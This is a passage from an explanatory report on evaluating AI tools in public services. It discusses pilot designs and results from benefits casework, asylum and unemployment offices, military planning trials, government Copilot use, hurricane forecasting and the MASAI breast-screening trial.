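The results of such a test could settle whether the manager's plan works. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who had been wrong took the AI's correct advice 64.3% of the time, and that those who had been right resisted its wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Suppose the agency's caseworkers did the same. In the earlier test, both the caseworkers and the AI wrongly refused 15 eligible applicants, and review wouldn't help them. Of the 41 whom only the caseworkers had refused, about 15 would still get a refusal.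 Of the 20 whom only the AI had refused, about 7 would. The total is 37. The same method gives the figures for wrongful approvals, and the last column shows what happens if staff accept 90% of the correct advice but resist only 20% of the wrong advice:

| | Caseworkers alone | AI alone | Review at the physicians' rates | Careless review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, out of 1,400 eligible | 56 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
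| Wrongly approved, out of 600 ineligible | 36 | 54 | 37 | 48 |

At the physicians' rates, review would keep nearly all of the AI's advantage on refusals and remove its disadvantage on approvals. This is possible because the caseworkers and the AI are about equally accurate and mostly make different mistakes. With careless review, 8% of ineligible applicants would still get assistance, compared with 6% now, and the agency couldn't rule out a shortfall of more than the two points it allows. The phrase "a caseworker reviews every decision" in a plan would describe both kinds of review.

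The time staff spend on each case determines whether the agency can afford the review and helps show whether they are really checking the AI's proposals. If checking a proposal takes 20 minutes and deciding from scratch takes 30, the agency would save about 16,700 hours a year on 100,000 applications, or roughly ten full-time jobs. If the average check takes two minutes on a file with a dozen documents, staff can't be reading them all. The agency can also keep recording the time spent on every case after launch, when it no longer knows the right answers. If checking times keep falling, staff may be getting quicker or may have stopped checking, and the agency can find out which by giving them another set of files with known errors.

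## Pilot studies and what governments have learned from them

In a trial at Colorado's unemployment insurance office, an AI tool did not make staff better or noticeably faster at their work, though all who used it found it useful and reviewers preferred its work to what the office had sent out in the past. Magesh and colleagues detected the lack of improvement only because they also measured the same people working without the tool. With a simpler design, the trial would have looked like a success, and most published government pilots have no comparison as good.

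### The Colorado trial

The study tested the tool described earlier, which suggests topics and drafts questions. The researchers randomly sampled 200 of 94,279 past claims in which the worker had quit, making sure the sample covered different kinds of claim and claimant. They excluded any claim that one of the eight participating adjudicators had originally handled. Each claim went to four of the eight, two working with the tool and two without it. The researchers randomly chose who started with the tool, and the adjudicators switched each week. They produced 788 drafts in total.

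Six people from the office's quality assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and said which would be better to send. Their 1,598 comparisons also included the AI's unedited drafts and the questions the office had originally sent.

This table shows what the office would have concluded from three simpler designs, and what the full design found:

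| Design | Result | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the users | All eight found the tool useful, and six would use it regularly | Adopt it |
| Compare the AI's drafts with past work | Reviewers preferred the AI's drafts 54% of the time and the past work 31% | Adopt it |
| Compare staff using the tool with past work | Probably a clear improvement, because the same staff without the tool also beat the past work, 56% to 26% | Adopt it |
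| Compare staff with and without the tool over the same period | No clear difference in quality (p = 0.37) and 4 seconds saved per draft (p = 0.8) | Expect no average gain for staff like these |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. A 4-second difference with a p-value of 0.8 implies that the true saving was probably less than a minute per draft, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a large saving. The paper calls the AI's advantage over past work significant, but that result rests on 90 comparisons and has a p-value of 0.1, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

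Half of the adjudicators believed the tool saved them time. It did seem to speed up claims that were already quick, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the time saved editing the draft. They also asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8. The extra questions might spare claimants another round of letters or just give them more to answer. The study didn't follow the claims far enough to show which.

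Magesh and colleagues give three possible reasons why even unaided staff did so much better than the office had in the past. The participants, whom managers helped choose, may have been more skilled than average. They had no backlog, and the trial's software put the relevant documents on one screen. People also tend to take more care when they know somebody is studying their work (the Hawthorne effect). Any of the three would make a useless tool look good compared with past work.

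The researchers infer that the AI performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so would probably help an overloaded office with many new staff. The inference is plausible, but "about as well" is generous, because reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the AI's unedited ones. The best evidence that the tool would help such an office comes from two adjudicators whose drafts were weaker than their colleagues' without the tool but as good with it. Both said it often helped them find new topics. Two people are too few to settle this, but the office could repeat the trial with new staff during a busy period.

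A better model might also change the result. The researchers used versions of Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, because the claims data had to stay on the state's own secure system. The pilot has since won a national award, and RegLab (2026), the Stanford group that ran it, quotes a representative of one of its funders calling it "a model for other states". The results give other states little reason to adopt the tool as it was, but they would do well to evaluate their own tools in the same way.

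### Choosing a design

The safest first step is a shadow run, in which the AI processes real applications as they arrive but nobody acts on its output. This tests the AI on the current mix of cases, the latest rules and the live connection to the agency's records, which a test on past files does not. The agency still needs experts to work out who was right when the AI and a caseworker disagree, because even a perfect AI would disagree with caseworkers whenever they were wrong, which is on 4.6% of applications at the invented benefits agency. A shadow run can't show what staff will do with the AI's proposals, because staff never see them.

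Before-and-after comparisons are inexpensive and need no control group, but they mix the effect of the AI with the effects of anything else that changed. Suppose the average wait for a decision falls from 21 days to 16 after an office starts using AI. If the wait in similar offices without AI fell from 21 days to 17 over the same months, the AI probably accounts for about one day of the five-day drop. An agency that plans to introduce a system everywhere can still get a control group by starting in a few offices at a time, in random order, and comparing them with the offices that don't have it yet.

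In a crossover, each person works both with and without the AI, as in Colorado. This keeps differences in skill between people from distorting the comparison. The Colorado adjudicators differed so much that a trial with separate groups would have needed far more people. The main weakness of a crossover is that staff may learn from the tool and apply what they learned in the weeks they work without it. For example, an adjudicator who has seen the AI ask about night shifts may start asking about them unprompted, which makes the tool's benefit look smaller than it is.

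Separate randomised groups avoid that problem, but the agency has to randomise either staff or applications. Randomising staff requires many caseworkers, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. For example, if the agency splits 40 caseworkers into two groups and checks 150 decisions by each caseworker, it has 6,000 decisions. If 1% of the variation in errors comes from differences between caseworkers, those decisions provide only as much information as about 2,400 independent ones (6,000 ÷ (1 + 149 × 0.01)). Randomising applications is more efficient, but each caseworker then switches between working with and without the AI many times a day, so what they learn in one condition carries over to the other even more easily.

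Reviewers should not know which cases involved AI, because those who are enthusiastic or suspicious about it will otherwise see what they expect. Blinding them takes little work, since the agency only has to remove the AI's formatting and any note saying that a caseworker used AI.

A pilot should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off and for the results most central to the agency's purpose to appear. An agency can measure time saved within a week, but it may need months to learn whether applicants got the right amount of help, had to appeal or gave up.

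### A trial that followed the public for three years

The Swiss government ran probably the best-designed published trial of AI in a government office. Switzerland assigns refugees to one of its cantons, or regions, and officials usually know little about where a particular family would do best. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of a statistical tool, not a chatbot, that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each canton and recommends placements to maximise overall employment.

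Between January 2020 and June 2023, a random draw gave each of about 2,000 cases (individuals or families) either the system's recommendation or a canton chosen roughly as before. Neither the officials nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received, and officials could overrule it. The two groups had separate but identical quotas for each canton, so the system couldn't succeed by sending more people to cantons with more jobs and leaving fewer places there for everyone else.

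In the control group, adults worked for 22.3% of the months in their first three years. The system raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 24 days of work per adult. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. After 36 months, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of control cases, and the system raised that share by 5.2 points.

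Employment in the two groups was almost the same for the first year, so a 12-month pilot would have found no benefit. For refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, there was no clear effect even after three years, probably because the system had learned from the job market before the COVID-19 pandemic. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain was 3.9 points. Bansak and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison between periods, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

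Several of the researchers had invented the method they were testing, but they published their main outcome and analysis plan beforehand, which limited their room to pick flattering results. For other agencies, the more important limitation is that the system was compared with the old procedure, which assigned cantons largely at random within the quotas. Outperforming a benefits caseworker who reads the file and applies the rules is much harder.

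### Comparison groups without random assignment

The UK Home Office piloted two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), staff with the summarising tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster per case than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, based on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Staff with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case, based on 270 cases with the tool and 214 without it.

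A comparison group makes these pilots more informative than most, but the department chose the offices because they were available, and staff logged their own times. Specialists also checked every summary before the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving doesn't include the time this took. It would disappear if a specialist needed 23 minutes to check a summary against a long transcript, but without any checks, about one summary in eleven would mislead the official or leave something out.

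The department also checked the quality of a sample of decisions and found similar results in both groups, but the pilot was too small to rule out a harmful drop in quality. A wrong asylum refusal can send someone back to persecution. If 80% of decisions passed the check in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points either way, even if the department had checked all 429 cases in the summarising pilot. A fall from 80% to 75% could easily go unnoticed.

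A year later the evidence was much the same. On 20 April, the responsible minister repeated the case numbers and the 9% in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). A week later the summarising tool was in operational use, and Norris said the department was still setting out how to evaluate it. He added that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. That rule is sensible, but it makes the time saving harder to explain. Users described the summary as a refresher on a case they already knew, which may explain some of the saving, but they may also have read less of the evidence. EIN, a British immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion that both tools filter the evidence by writing new text for the official to consider, which could give applicants grounds to challenge decisions.

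Nava's chatbot, used in the caseworker experiment described earlier, also went through a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that 65% of those with access used it. The average user sent 14 prompts, or about one a week, and use declined over time. A comparison with caseworkers who didn't have the chatbot was inconclusive because the groups were small and few people answered the final survey. The 40% average accuracy gain that the summary puts first comes from the randomised experiment with prepared questions, not from the pilot.

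The reasons people gave for not using the chatbot had little to do with its accuracy. Nava found that some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others missed local information such as nearby shelters, preferred official websites, or worried that its rules were out of date. An agency can learn this only from a pilot in which people do their real work, since participants in an experiment see the AI's suggestion whether or not they would have asked for it.

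### Contests between AI and staff

The US Air Force has tested AI tools that write battle plans, for example by choosing which aircraft should strike which targets, in a series of short experiments. In the first, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force reported planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. A general then told reporters that some of the AI's plans wouldn't work. The mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, were subtle and therefore hard for a busy officer to catch.

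The official release, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more upbeat. It described the tools' accuracy as "on par" with people's and said that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. That may well be right, since the makers had only two weeks to build the tools. But an adjustment identified after seeing the failures still needs to be tested on new problems.

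In the third experiment, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans from military staff, who took about 19 minutes. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, presents this as a dramatic improvement in quality. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the officer in charge gave several caveats. The organisers had deliberately given staff unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and heavy time pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the data so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

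The 97% is also the winner's score, and luck tends to inflate the best of several scores. Suppose six tools each produce a viable plan 90% of the time, and judges look at 30 plans from each. There is a 70% chance that at least one tool will produce 29 or more viable plans, a score of about 97% or higher. The agency would need to test the winner again, alone, to know how good it is. These problems don't cast doubt on the speed result, since no plausible flaw in the design could explain the difference between eight seconds and 16 minutes. The series has continued in 2026 with a wargame in May, covered by DefenseScoop, and a two-week experiment, described in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Both accounts report that AI can significantly improve or speed up military command.

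An Australian test had the opposite result, and it shows how quickly such results can go out of date. In 2024 Amazon Web Services tested for Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, whether AI could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. It used Llama2-70B, a model from 2023, and ten ASIC staff did the same job from similar instructions. Reviewers who didn't know AI was involved scored the staff's summaries at 81% and the AI's at 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The AI was especially bad at finding references to ASIC's documents in a long text, and Riotact (2024) reports that reviewers found wrong information and missing nuance in its summaries.

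The blind marking was a strength, and the result was probably right for that model, but it is almost no evidence of what current models can do with long documents. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* notes that ASIC itself expected later models to do better. The test material is still useful, because anyone with the submissions, the staff summaries and the marking guide could run a current model on them within days.

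### Pilots without a control group

The best-known figure from a government AI pilot is probably the 26 minutes a day that British civil servants reported saving with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 staff in 12 organisations had the tool for three months in late 2024, and 82% of users said they wouldn't want to give it up.

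The 26-minute figure comes from 7,115 survey responses. Staff chose a range for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. About 64% of participants didn't answer. If those people saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. That would still be about 33 hours a year, which could justify a licence if staff used the time for useful work, but the researchers couldn't tell how staff had spent it.

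The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and ran its own, more careful evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 staff kept a diary of their tasks and estimated how long each would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators then subtracted the time staff spent on output they never used and on tasks they did only because they had the tool. This cut the average time saved on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on making images into a loss of half an hour.

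The evaluators also watched six staff with Copilot and five without it do the same short exercises, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used the tool. Accuracy is out of 5:

| Exercise | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Write emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
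| Make slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analyse data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, each figure could reflect one person's skill, and the tool has changed a lot since 2024. Even so, staff reported in their diaries that they saved time on data analysis, while those whom the evaluators watched doing the exercises were slower and less accurate with Copilot. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, although it hadn't set out to measure this and collected little data on it.

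Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 organisations kept their Copilot licences anyway, and that the government has since expanded to 31,000. That may be a reasonable decision for an office assistant, where an error usually wastes a few minutes, but it would be a poor precedent for a system that proposes benefit refusals.

The pilots of GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance, had no control group either, but evaluators measured accuracy, which is more useful than satisfaction. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes pilots with 10,136 users on the web and 641 in the government's app. Experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the first measurement to 90% in the latest. The team found that some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer confidently, so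 they taught it to ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of such questions get an accurate answer.

Inaccurate answers were often just incomplete, which the service counts as an error, so its marking is stricter than it may sound. There is no comparison with people who look for the same information themselves on the website or by telephone. The chatbot is a large improvement if those people find a complete answer only 60% of the time, but not if they find one 90% of the time. The user survey is weak evidence because only 45 people in the app pilot answered it, so the reported 73% who found the chatbot useful are probably 33 people. The government decided to release GOV.UK Chat to all users of its app and then test it across the website.

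This table puts the pilots in order, from the strongest evidence about the system's effect to the weakest:

| Pilot | Comparison | What was measured | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss refugee placement | Random, blind, same period | Employment over three years | A modest gain over near-random placement |
| Colorado unemployment questions | Random crossover, blind grading | Quality of drafts and recorded time | No large average gain for eight skilled staff |
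| Home Office asylum tools | Similar staff, not random | Self-logged time and sampled quality | Probably some time saved, but little known about quality |
| Air Force battle plans | Staff on unfamiliar problems | Speed and viability of plans | Much greater speed, but uncertain quality |
| Australian summaries | Staff on the same documents, blind grading | Quality of summaries | A 2023 model was worse than staff |
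| Los Angeles chatbot | Small group, not random | Use and survey answers | Use declined, and the benefit is unknown |
| Business department's Copilot | Five people in short exercises | Diaries, times and accuracy | Help with some writing, with no clear gain in productivity |
| GOV.UK Chat | None | Accuracy of answers | About 90% accuracy, but no known advantage over other sources |
| Cross-government Copilot | None | Self-reported time and satisfaction | Many users liked it |

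The order would change for other questions. GOV.UK Chat ranks near the bottom because nobody measured the alternative, but the evidence on its error rate is better than for some pilots above it.

### Why pilots look too good

People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without a tool, and one that writes a first page in seconds feels fast even if the editing takes half an hour. In Colorado, where the software timed every draft, half of the users thought it saved them time, but the records didn't show a saving. Self-reports can still help an agency choose which tasks to time. The British diaries and observed exercises both indicated that Copilot helped with summarising, so an agency could now time that task properly.

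Volunteers and keen respondents add to the problem. The business department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. Volunteers sent in 82% of the diaries the department received, so they were about twice as likely as the others to return one. Among those who replied, the department found no difference in satisfaction between the two groups. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the majority who didn't reply thought.

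The department's usage records give a rough check on the 26-minute figure. On an average working day, about 30% of its licence holders used Copilot, and the average holder performed 72 actions in 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes for the average holder to save 26 minutes a day. Summarising a long report might save that much, but it isn't plausible for most emails. In the cross-government survey, 39% of respondents said they used Copilot several times a day. They were probably much heavier users than the average licence holder, or overestimated their use.

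Pilots also get support that ordinary use won't. Managers pick capable staff, vendors fix problems within hours, and someone checks the output before it can do damage, as the Home Office's specialists did. Unless the agency plans to provide this support permanently, it should withdraw the support partway through the pilot and keep measuring.

### Why pilots look too bad

A pilot can underestimate what AI can do, most obviously when it tests an early model, as the Australian test did. Poor set-up can matter as much. If the British government had judged GOV.UK Chat on its first score of 76%, it would have rejected a system that later reached 90% after better models and many changes by its developers. The second Air Force experiment tested what companies could build in two weeks.

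Staff may also need time to learn. In the business department, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, though enthusiasts may have practised more. Microsoft says users can take up to 11 weeks to start forming a habit, which would be most of a three-month trial. But the company has an interest in longer trials, and use fell over 14 weeks in Los Angeles, so an agency shouldn't assume that time will help.

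A pilot can also miss a real benefit because it is too small, because the control group learns what the tool teaches, or because the staff are already so good that there is little to improve. Any of these might apply in Colorado.

People can excuse every failure in a pilot by saying that the next model will be better. This is often true, since models improve fast, but it is a prediction about a different system. An agency can test that prediction by keeping the pilot's cases, answer key and control group results, and running the new version on the same cases. This costs far less than the first pilot, but it works only if the developers haven't used those cases to adjust the system.

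### A pilot for the benefits agency

The hypothetical agency has an AI that refuses fewer eligible applicants than its caseworkers do but approves more ineligible ones. The agency wants to know what happens when caseworkers use the AI's proposals. It could begin with a four-week shadow run on all new applications, about 7,700. If the AI's error rate is clearly higher than in the test on past files, the agency should find out why before any caseworker sees a proposal.

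In the main pilot, 40 caseworkers alternate between weeks with the AI and weeks without it, and a random draw decides who starts with it. Suppose the agency hopes the AI will cut wrongful refusals from 4% to 2.5% of eligible applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, it needs about 2,200 eligible applicants in each condition, which takes roughly 6,250 applications in all. The agency receives that many in just over three weeks.

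Checking the decisions takes the most time. If two experts each spent half an hour on every file, they would need 6,250 hours, nearly four years of one person's work. To find wrongful refusals, however, the agency needs to check only the refused files, about 30% of the total, which would take about 1,900 hours. Because the applications in the two conditions are alike, it can then compare wrongful refusals per application without knowing exactly how many applicants were eligible. It should also check a random sample of approvals, because a system that approved everyone would otherwise appear to make no errors.

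Three weeks is also too short because caseworkers may still be checking the AI's proposals carefully while it is new, and some families won't yet have appealed or applied again. The agency could run the pilot for six months, check refusals from the first and last months, and repeat the test with planted errors near the end to see whether staff still catch them. Throughout, it can track decision times, appeals and new applications from refused households, which it already records for every case.

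A pilot affects real families, even where the rules exempt trials, as American rules do. The agency should tell applicants that it is running a trial. It should also have a second caseworker review every refusal of a household with no income before it takes effect, both with and without the AI, so that the comparison stays fair. Before the pilot starts, the agency should write down what would end it early. If checks on the first month's refusals find clearly more wrongful refusals with the AI than without it, the agency should switch the AI off and reopen the affected cases.

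## Storm forecasting and breast screening as cases of strong evidence

Storm forecasting and breast screening have produced some of the best evidence on AI in public work. Most of the cost of the benefits agency's pilot comes from working out which decisions were right. Storm forecasters avoid nearly all of that cost because everyone can see within days where a hurricane went. In breast screening the answer takes longer, but many missed cancers come to light before the next screening.

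### How the National Hurricane Center scores forecasts

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of each storm's centre and its maximum wind speed for times from 12 hours to five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain the scoring in *Forecast Verification Report*. After each storm, the NHC draws up a "best track", a smoothed record of the storm's position and strength. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

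The scoring rules leave little room to choose results that make forecasts look better. If forecasters issue a special update after a sudden change, the NHC still scores the original forecast. When it compares models, it uses only the cases that all of them forecast. Many computer models finish too late to inform the current forecast, so the NHC shifts their previous run to match the storm's current position and scores that version, because it is what forecasters had.

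The NHC also measures how hard each season's storms were to predict. It runs a simple model that uses only how storms usually behave and how the current one has been moving, and defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the simple model's. For Atlantic storms in 2025, the simple model's two-day position forecasts were off by 191.0 nautical miles on average and the official forecasts by 49.2, a skill of 74%. Official five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed had errors 50% larger in 2025 than in the previous five years, but the simple model's errors were 90% larger, so the storms were harder to predict. Without such a comparison, an agency might blame a new AI system for a run of difficult cases or credit it for a run of easy ones.

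The baseline is also long. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2005), a web page that staff still update, the digital record of track errors goes back to 1970 and that of intensity errors to 1990. Anyone who builds a new model can compare it with decades of official forecasts.

### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model that learns from past weather and from records of nearly 5,000 storms, whereas traditional models solve the equations of the atmosphere. In Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the developers report a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The NHC then tried the model live in 2025. This table gives the average errors for that season from Cangialosi and colleagues, with the official forecast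 first and DeepMind's second:

| | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.3 / 11.5 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

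DeepMind's error in forecasting storm tracks was 18% smaller than the official forecast's three days ahead in the Atlantic and 22% smaller five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. For wind speed, the two were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, and the official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10, reports that DeepMind beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at most lead times, but in the final figures it did so at three of the eight.

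The small gap in the five-day Atlantic forecasts means little. It rests on 59 forecasts, many issued a few hours apart for the same storm, so one storm that the model misjudged could account for it.

The 2026 results are better for DeepMind. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones.

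These are mid-season figures, and much of the season's activity was in the Pacific, where DeepMind's five-day advantage had been largest the year before. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports only ten named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic all year, while Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. The 30% may therefore overstate the model's advantage for the US Gulf and Atlantic coasts. The NHC finished its report on the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so the official scores for 2026 will probably not appear until next spring.

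The official forecasters could also consult DeepMind's model while they worked, so the comparison is between the AI alone and people who had the AI among their tools, much like the benefits agency's caseworkers. It shows that the forecasters would often have predicted a storm's track more accurately if they had followed the model more closely.

This evidence is not fully independent. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez all co-wrote DeepMind's paper about the model, so some of the people who score it also helped to present it. The scoring rules leave them little discretion, but an outside check is still useful. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested a DeepMind weather model against the leading European physics-based system. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, DeepMind's model put more probability on the places where the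 storm went, but it tended to underestimate peak winds.

### Where the model is weaker and how forecasters use it

Forecasters treat DeepMind's output as one source among several. In 2026 the NHC added the model to some of its consensus aids, which blend several models' forecasts, according to Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialists then use live data from aircraft and satellites to decide which models fit a given storm.

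One reason to keep people in charge is that an individual model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track was the most accurate overall but jumped around at first, while the official forecast moved steadily east. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate an island needs a forecast that won't reverse six hours later. The NHC measures this consistency separately from accuracy and accepts slightly larger errors to get it. That may well be the right trade, but a gap of 30% is a lot of accuracy to give up for steadiness if it persists.

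DeepMind's other weak point is predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. In 2025 its model was the best at predicting this two or three days ahead, but it struggled at shorter range. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, the model had the best track forecast but predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the NHC's blended forecast.

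The AI model from the European weather centre (ECMWF) is a starker example of uneven capability. In 2025 it beat the official track forecasts but had essentially no skill on intensity, so an agency that had approved it for "hurricane forecasting" based on its track scores would have badly underestimated the winds. The centre's own paper, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, reports that a correction has since cut the intensity error on 2025 data to about a third of its previous level.

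In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett praises the AI models' early forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in 2025, but won't treat one storm as proof of a tool's value. He also says that the official forecast is better than any individual model, but the NHC's own track scores for 2025 don't support this.

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, the choice of score can decide which forecasting model looks better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models predicted records too rarely and the physics-based model predicted them too often. The physics-based model therefore tended to win when the researchers scored only the records that occurred,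 because that method doesn't penalize false alarms. The AI models generally won on scores that also counted false alarms.

### Breast screening: from the 2021 review to MASAI

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently and resolve any disagreement. In 2021 the committee that advises the UK on screening commissioned a review of whether AI could take over some of this reading. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) covered 12 studies with a total of 131,822 women. Three large studies compared 36 AI systems with the decisions radiologists had made in practice. Thirty-four of the systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together.

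In five smaller studies, by contrast, every AI system outperformed a single radiologist. But the radiologists read test images in a laboratory, and nearly half of the 1,086 women had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. No study had followed women whose screening used AI from the start, and the review concluded that the evidence was too weak to support adoption.

These findings are now dated, and the strongest evidence since then comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. The trial therefore tested radiologists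 working with AI, which is how a screening programme would use it.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

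Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The last row, published in January 2026, shows the trial's main outcome, cancers that appear between screenings. These include cancers the radiologists missed, so a rise would have meant that the lighter workload was harming women.

To show that the AI was non-inferior, the trial had to rule out a rate of such cancers 20% higher with AI than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI passed narrowly. If each group had had 90 such cancers, the interval would have reached about 34% higher and the AI would have failed, even with 106,000 women in the trial.

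MASAI leaves open how much the extra detections help. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women went through unnecessary treatment. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers belong to each group.

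### What screening authorities decided

Authorities have taken different approaches. The region around Copenhagen began using AI in routine screening in November 2021, nearly two years before MASAI's first results. In February 2025 the UK government announced its own trial, EDITH, which is to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether one specialist with AI can safely do the work of two.

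*UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Seedat and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence the committee wants. A high detection rate isn't enough, because the committee also asks which kinds of cancer the AI finds, how many cancers appear between screenings, how many healthy women get a false alarm, and how staff behave when they work with the AI. It wants studies that follow women through real screening.

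MASAI answers much of this for Sweden, but it used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and its radiologists were mostly experienced. The UK invites women for screening every three years and Sweden every 18 to 24 months, so a cancer missed in the UK has longer to grow. I think this justifies another trial, but if the Swedish result holds in the UK, each year of delay would leave some women with cancers that AI would have helped to find.

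### What the two cases have in common

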